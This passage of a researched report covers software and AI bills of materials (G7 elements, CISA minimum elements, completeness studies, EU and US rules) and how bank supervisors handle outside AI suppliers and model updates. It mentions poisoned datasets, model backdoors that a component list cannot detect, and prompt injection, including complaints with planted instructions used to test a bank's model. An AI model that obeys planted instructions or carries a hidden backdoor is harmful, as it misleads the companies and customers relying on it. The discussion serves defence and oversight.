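The agencies state that the elements are "not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. They also expect to revise the elements. The French agency ANSSI's notice, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the rapid development of AI as the reason.

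The working group considered adding an element for autonomy, meaning how much a system decides for itself. It agreed that autonomy matters for cybersecurity and could help people estimate the damage from a compromise, but left the element out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. This is a serious omission for AI agents. An assistant that drafts emails and one that pays invoices could have identical entries for their models, datasets and libraries, even though a prompt injection could do far more harm in the second. A careful author could still record the difference under data flow or security controls, but no element is specifically for this.

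### The general SBOM and the two file formats

The G7 elements add to the information that any SBOM should contain. CISA and 17 partner agencies updated that general list on 29 July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Nine of the list's 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, and the other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies.

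The update is stricter than the 2021 version, which asked only for top-level dependencies, the libraries that a product uses directly. An SBOM should now include the libraries that those libraries use in turn. If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. This helps buyers because a supplier that doesn't know where a component came from poses a different problem from one that withholds the information.

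The general list could still leave out the most important parts of an AI system, because CISA lets authors exclude files that aren't code, such as datasets and safetensors models. CISA leaves the extra elements for AI to the G7 document, which also defines a dependency more broadly. For CISA, a dependency means that one component needs another to operate, while the G7 definition also covers a component "largely derived" from another. The hospital tool runs on its own fine-tuned model and no longer needs the original open-weight model, so only the G7 definition clearly covers the link between the two models.

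CISA names two widely used formats for SBOMs, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both produce files that a program can search. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, treats a model as another component, with its licence, documentation and links attached. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that the dataset profile has fields for sources, collection, preprocessing, known biases and anonymisation. (AIBOM, short for AI bill of materials, is another name for an SBOM for AI.)

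A list in either format can identify a library with a package URL such as "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7", which gives the source, name and version. A company with 300 products can then search all their SBOMs for that URL at once.

### Three questions about the hospital tool

Part of the hospital tool's list might look like this, with invented entries:

| Component | Version | Hash | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
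| The tool's own model | 2.1 | Recorded | Open-weight model, fine-tuned on the report dataset |
| Open-weight model | 3.0 | Recorded | Developer named, training data unknown |
| Dataset of radiology reports | January 2026 release | Recorded | 14 hospitals, listed by name |
| LiteLLM | 1.82.6 | Recorded | PyPI |
| Hosted checking model | Withheld | Unknown | Supplier named, training data withheld |

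On 24 March 2026, the company's engineers need to know whether the tool contains one of the malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. The list shows 1.82.6, so the tool itself contains neither, provided the company made the list after building the tool. A list made from the source code beforehand might record only that the tool accepts any recent version of LiteLLM. This is why both the G7 and CISA want an SBOM to state the stage at which it was made. The list also doesn't cover the libraries behind the hosted model, so the company has to ask the model's supplier about those.

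Suppose the dataset's curators announce that someone has tampered with one hospital's reports in every release since December 2025. The list shows that the company fine-tuned its model on the January 2026 release, so the model is affected and the company can start preparing a clean dataset for retraining. If the list gave only the dataset's name, the engineers would first have to find out which release they had used. If the announcement concerned poisoned web pages instead, the company couldn't tell whether the open-weight model was trained on them, because that model's training data is unknown.

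The company can't use the list to find out whether the model contains a backdoor, even if it fills in all 50 elements and adds a clean backdoor scan. The list becomes useful once someone else finds a backdoor in version 3.0 of the open-weight model, because every company with a complete list can then identify the products built on that version, including those that use fine-tuned copies.

### How complete the lists are in practice

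The hospital tool's list is better than most companies could compile from public information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% had their training datasets listed in the site's metadata. Only 29.6% had a base model listed, though some of the rest may have been trained from scratch.

Documentation seems to be better for models that people actually use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page and produces a CycloneDX file. These are some of their results:

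| Information | Share of lists that contain it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |

Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A rule requiring companies to fill in every field could also lead them to enter placeholder text.

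The tool also scores each list for completeness. The average was 54.31 out of 100, which sounds like a list that is half finished, but the score is too generous. A list gets 20 points for the file's basic structure, such as the name of its format and its serial number. A model with the lowest result that Erfan and colleagues observed in each of the five categories would still score

20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1,

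or 46.6 after a 5% penalty for missing fields. That was in fact the lowest score in the study. A regulator who set a pass mark of 45 would approve every list, including those with no licence and no dataset.

Some of the gaps may come from the tool. Seven fields about the model, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 lists. It is hard to believe that no publisher had written about these subjects, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. The field for autonomy, the subject that the G7 agencies left out, was also always empty. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that such tools mostly read the model card, the description on a model's page, and don't check the documents it links to for missing information.

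Tools for ordinary software also perform poorly, although they have had more time to mature. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 software projects in October 2024 and repeated the test with newer versions a year later. The tools' average agreement on which packages a project contained was between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the programming language. The tools correctly identified fewer than 20% of the packages' licences. The main problems remained a year later, and some tools produced different results from their earlier versions.

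These results conflict with CISA's explanation for one of its changes. The 2021 document called for recipients to tolerate mistakes, but CISA now writes that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The tools in the study worked from source code, and a list made during or after the build may be better. Still, if two tools produce different lists for the same product, at least one list is wrong or covers something different. An engineer who searches an SBOM for LiteLLM and doesn't find it can't be sure that the product doesn't contain it.

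A tool with access to the developer's own records may do better than one that reads public pages. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that takes information from a developer's project, including experiment logs and source code, and writes it in SPDX format. The tool produced 124 fields for eight projects, and its creators rated 59% of them as perfect and another 32% as good. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the creators graded their own tool on a small sample. The approach makes sense because logs record a model's training settings automatically, while an outsider depends on what someone chose to publish. The tool had trouble documenting the model's limitations, which often aren't in the project files.

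### Why suppliers and buyers hold back

*Driving AI Transparency*, a memo by Friedman and Leiserson (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes how suppliers and buyers delay each other. Suppliers don't know which information to collect, so they may collect too little or spend money on data that nobody uses. If every customer asks for something different, they must also produce several versions of the same list. Buyers struggle to ask for a useful list while nobody agrees on what it should contain, and lists in different forms are expensive to process.

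Trade secrets are another obstacle, since many of the largest commercial developers won't disclose their training data or which earlier models they built on. The information is often missing for the most widely used models, where a single poisoned dataset could affect the most customers. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to mark these gaps explicitly and hope this will gradually make secrecy less acceptable. That will probably work only if buyers can turn to a more open supplier.

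Friedman and Leiserson also criticise the G7 document, arguing that elements that are "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a baseline. This objection is weak, because CISA's general elements create no new requirements either, and a contract can make either list binding. Their complaint that elements such as "security controls" are open-ended is more convincing, because two honest suppliers could describe the same safeguards so differently that software could not compare their answers. They also fault the G7 agencies for not developing the list with a wide range of companies and researchers. Friedman led the US government's earlier work on SBOMs, which used that kind of open process, so he has experience of it but also a reason to favour it.

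They propose developing a standard list and the demand for it together. Contracts would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their software, models and datasets and to assess new risks promptly. Meanwhile, a working group would agree on the minimum elements of an AIBOM. Their model legislation includes 21 suggested fields on models and datasets for the group to consider, and a full SBOM would accompany the list. Officials would have 540 days to finish the document and another 180 to write it into government contracts, so the requirement would reach suppliers after about two years.

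Friedman and Leiserson concede that in the first stage, customers wouldn't see the inventory and would have to take the supplier's word that it exists and is good enough. A buyer could test the supplier's claim by naming a library and giving the supplier a day to report which of its products contain it.

### Where the law requires an SBOM

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of most products with digital elements, such as routers and password managers, to document their products' components, partly through an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk uses take effect nine days earlier.

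The Act requires less than CISA recommends. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer whose product uses LiteLLM only through another library could leave it out. The Act doesn't expressly require a list of training datasets. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request, but they don't have to give it to customers, who may need it most on the day of an attack.

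The Act's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. But both periods start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and for the first 15 months it has no duty under the Act to keep an SBOM. A company that doesn't know its product contains a library may therefore not realise it has anything to report.

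Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. If such a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must show that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, the risk assessment should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

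An SBOM could therefore help show that recruitment software installed on an employer's computers complies with Article 15. This doesn't apply to the hospital tool if it is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. The AI Act itself requires technical documentation of a high-risk system's components and training data, but it doesn't require an SBOM.

The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act was published on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its support, and more than 30 other standards are in preparation. IBF Solutions identifies it as EN 40000-1-2, which comes with a vocabulary, EN 40000-1-1. The SBOM requirement is among the Act's rules on handling vulnerabilities,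 which have a separate draft standard, CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). The public enquiry on the draft closed in March 2026, and the final version has not yet been published.

US federal purchasing has moved in the opposite direction. On 23 January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, stopped requiring software suppliers to attest in a standard form that they followed secure development practices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Under OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), agencies "may also choose" contract terms that require a supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, such a term should cover the software running in production.

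Agencies must still keep complete inventories of their own software and hardware and write their own assurance policies, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). An agency probably can't know which libraries and models it runs unless its suppliers provide that information, so some agencies may ask for SBOMs anyway. The FDA's SBOM requirement for medical devices comes from a statute, which an OMB memo can't change. The hospital tool could therefore need an SBOM to be sold in the United States but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

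### Lists don't stop attacks

OMB defended its change by arguing that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). OMB was criticising the attestation form, but the same complaint applies to SBOMs, because a list of components does not itself stop an attack. A company may protect itself better by separating its build systems or restricting what its model can do than by filling in 50 elements.

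The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concedes much of this. It says an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and that companies must connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. CISA makes a similar point and claims that SBOMs significantly shorten the response to a new vulnerability, but it gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for a library such as LiteLLM, where the alternative is to search every product by hand, but much less so for a poisoned model, because there may never be an advisory about it.

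A list also gives buyers something to enforce. Friedman and Leiserson point out that if a buyer finds a component that isn't on the supplier's list, the supplier may have breached the contract. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the component is dangerous.

A company can also use the list to control what runs, by having its software refuse any component whose hash isn't on it. On 24 March, this check would have kept LiteLLM 1.82.7 out of the hospital tool before anyone knew it was malicious. The check wouldn't have kept out a poisoned model that the company had already approved. For libraries and model files, a regulator would get far more security from the list by requiring this check than by only asking to see the list.

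## Banks and their outside AI suppliers

A bank that uses a language model over the internet never receives the model file, so it has no hash to check and can't scan the model for backdoors. Supervisors have long dealt with similar problems because banks rent software and computing power that they can't inspect. Supervisors generally hold the bank responsible for the service and expect it to secure certain rights by contract. In Europe, supervisors also directly supervise a few very large suppliers.

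### DORA, from the register to the exit plan

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It has no separate rules for AI. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company that provides software, cloud computing or data analytics counts as a technology supplier. The law therefore covers hosted language models too.

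Article 28 requires each bank to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and to mark those that support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would seriously harm the bank, or if performing it badly would put the bank in serious breach of financial law. For these functions, the register must also cover the subcontractors the service depends on. For example, a bank might buy complaint-handling software from one company, which uses a second company's model on a third company's cloud. If the bank classes complaint handling as important, all three should be in the register. Otherwise, it may list only the first.

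Article 30 prescribes what the contracts must contain:

| Subject | What the contract must provide | Applies to | Difficulty with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontracting | Whether the supplier may pass on important work, and on what conditions | All contracts | The model's developer may itself be a subcontractor |
| Help in an incident | Assistance free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand | All contracts | The supplier may not regard a wrong answer as an incident |
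| Audit | Access for the bank, its auditors and its supervisor | Critical or important functions | An auditor can check how the supplier tests updates, but can't find a backdoor by reading the parameters |
| Exit | A transition period during which the service continues | Critical or important functions | Instructions written for one model may work badly with another |

A bank must report a major technology incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first and a final one within a month after that. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of the bank's systems and harms its data or services. The theft of credentials, as in the LiteLLM attack, would fit this definition, but a routine update that makes a model's answers worse probably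 wouldn't, because it involves no security breach.

The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, also use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical and need direct oversight. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for important functions and how easily they could replace it. One of the three authorities then becomes each critical supplier's lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can't force the supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service.

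### The suppliers under direct oversight

The three European Supervisory Authorities designated their first 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The suppliers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

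The United Kingdom has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chose four companies (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle), and regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026 (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). According to the news site Verdict, the four companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

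None of the four designated companies is mainly a developer of AI models, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out models through their clouds. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) explains that the oversight applies only to systemic services for the financial sector. It may therefore not cover a particular language model. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for critical AI and cloud providers to be designated. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the four names but thinks the government may later need to add specific AI firms.

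Figures on how far banks depend on a few AI suppliers are scarce and somewhat old. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a third of financial firms' AI applications came from outside suppliers. The three cloud providers that firms named most often accounted for 73% of all mentions of cloud providers, and the top three model providers for 44% of mentions of model providers. These shares don't measure spending or use, and they predate most banks' experiments with agents. They may also understate the dependence on models, because a bank that buys AI products from three vendors could be using the same model in all of them.

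Regulators have mostly worried about outages. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few providers "could increase financial stability risks" (HM Treasury, 2024). In October 2025 a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. When banks share a model, a successful prompt injection or a faulty update from the supplier could also lead many of them to make the same mistakes while the service appears to run normally.

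### US guidance on model risk

US supervisors have traditionally focused on how a bank validates its models. Their main guidance from 2011 was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered "model risk", the danger that a wrong or misused model will lead to bad decisions or losses.

SR 11-7 applied the same principles to vendors' models as to a bank's own. The bank was to obtain evidence of the model's design, intended use and test results. Since vendors often kept their code secret, the bank could rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the effect on the outputs. The agencies also expected the bank to monitor the model's results on its own customers, validate material changes and plan for losing the vendor.

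On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text still covers vendor products and their validation, but is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore still covers a vendor's conventional fraud-scoring model but not a hosted language model, which is much harder to examine.

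The agencies also said that the guidance isn't enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, so it is less strict than it sounds, even for conventional models. However, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* points out that the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A footnote, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, lets a bank's own governance determine suitable controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover.

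The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of generative AI and agents. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, so a simple program that can start payments may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal texts (OCC, 2026). It also covers attacks on AI, including prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and model extraction, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

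Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that most of the wording in the OCC's framework is permissive, describing what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A bank would still be sensible to prepare for the questions in it, because examiners can ask them under existing risk management rules.

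### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover every financial institution and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that an institution remains accountable for AI that others develop or operate. MAS expects institutions to apply controls in proportion to the risk, including testing, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management.

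The MAS guidelines are also more specific about what to do when a supplier won't explain its model. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, the bank should obtain adequate assurance that the AI suits its intended use and add its own controls where the assurance falls short. If the risk still exceeds the bank's limits, the bank should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. MAS leaves the bank to decide how much assurance is enough.

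For minor uses, such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, the guidelines require only a basic policy, such as a ban on entering confidential information (The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and the controls on testing and suppliers start a year later.

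### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose a bank rents a language model that reads customers' complaints, marks the urgent ones and drafts replies. The bank validates the model in March, and in June the supplier replaces it with a newer version under the same name.

| Rules | Does the supplier have to give notice? | Does the bank have to revalidate? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Only under certain contract terms | It must test changes to its own systems, but a supplier's update may not count as one |
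| US model risk guidance of 2026 | No | No, because it excludes generative AI |
| OCC framework | No, but examiners may ask how the contract deals with changes | No, though the bank "may" document the model's purpose again |
| Singapore's guidelines | Not directly, since they address financial institutions | They expect proportionate testing and change management from October 2028 |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Designated suppliers report major incidents, which a routine update is not | It sets duties for suppliers, not banks |

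The contract terms that DORA requires come closest to a duty to give notice of model changes. For a critical or important function, the supplier must agree to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. If the contract promises only 99.9% availability, a new model may not affect that promise. The bank would need a service level for the model's answers, such as a requirement that it flag at least 95% of urgent complaints. Even then, the supplier might sincerely believe that the new version is better and see nothing to report.

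ETSI's voluntary standard requires operators to tell users before updating a model, but it binds the supplier only if the contract refers to it. A bank with enough bargaining power should therefore ask for notice of every model change, whatever effect the supplier expects, and for a period in which both the old and new versions are available. Small banks may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

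Revalidation is the weaker point in all these regimes. SR 11-7 expected banks to validate material changes, which would have suited this case, but its replacement excludes the model. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when updates or suppliers' modifications change its behaviour. The OCC is right, but its framework doesn't require revalidation. The EU AI Act wouldn't fill the gap either, because it treats credit scoring as high-risk but not ordinary complaint handling.

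### What the bank can test from outside

The bank can learn a good deal without access to the model. It could keep 400 old complaints with staff-checked answers and run them through the service every night. Suppose, as an invented example, that the March version marks 376 correctly (94%) and the June version 364 (91%). If the bank treated the results as two separate samples, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

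But both versions read the same complaints, so the bank can look at the individual answers that changed. Suppose 20 went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. If the new version were no worse, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 20 or more out of 28 being for the worse would be

P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(28, k) / 2²⁸, for k from 20 to 28,

or about 1.8%. The bank therefore has good reason to suspect the update. Since language models can give different answers to the same text, it should also run the set several times before any update, to see how many answers change anyway.

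The nightly test also limits the damage. If the bank receives 1,000 complaints a day and the supplier changes the model at noon, the new version handles about 500 complaints before midnight. If it makes three more mistakes per hundred than the old one, staff would have about 15 more complaints to find and review. That is tolerable for most complaints, but a bank that let the same model freeze accounts or pay refunds might want to test each new version before using it.

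Some suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which gives the bank time to do this. The bank still can't prove that the version stays the same, and the supplier could change a filter or a hidden instruction around the model without changing the version number. A nightly test would reveal such a change only if it affected the results for the stored complaints.

The bank needs to test security separately. It can give the old and new models complaints that contain planted instructions, such as an order to mark a fraud report as resolved, and check whether the new model obeys more of them. This would catch an update that weakened a known defence but would probably miss new attacks and backdoors. Ordinary software should therefore prevent the model from closing a complaint or paying money without approval, and the bank should be able to return to manual handling at short notice.

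### Do banks need rules written for AI?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that a bank's duties should depend on what can go wrong, not on how the supplier built its product. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that US regulators were relying on existing frameworks for models, suppliers and consumer protection, while asking banks detailed questions about vendors, subcontractors and "kill switches" (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). An advantage of this approach is that supervisors can adapt their questions in weeks. By October they were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

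Critics reply that broad principles leave too much to each bank. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The OCC's spring report also lists some of these difficulties, namely data poisoning and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

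Neutral rules also depend on examiners who can insist on a remedy. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three US agencies to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*). The FDIC is asking how its technology examinations can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, because it doesn't want to deter banks from trying new tools. That concern is reasonable, but it applies much more to a trial with staff than to a model that already handles customer complaints.

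Existing rules deal well with registers, outages, audits and exit plans, and there is little reason to rewrite them for AI. They work badly when a service stays available but its behaviour changes. A short addition could cover most of that gap by requiring suppliers to announce model changes and keep the old version running for, say, 30 days, and requiring banks to repeat their tests before switching. Running two versions would increase suppliers' computing costs, and urgent security fixes would need an exception.

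None of these supervisors appears to have a binding rule that specifically requires adversarial testing of a bank's AI models. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that MAS's 2025 draft listed prompt injection and data poisoning as risks, but the draft does not appear to require testing for them. DORA comes closest, because it requires most banks to test the systems behind critical or important functions every year. Some large institutions must also hire or assign testers to imitate real attackers on live systems at least every three years. The testers could plant instructions for a bank's language model in a complaint, but a bank could also pass the exercise without anyone attacking the model.

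DORA allows several banks to share such an exercise when they use the same supplier. This would suit hosted models, because 50 banks that rent the same model could share a skilled team that spends weeks attacking it, which few of them could afford alone. Each bank would then only need to test what it had added, such as its own instructions and the tools the model can use.
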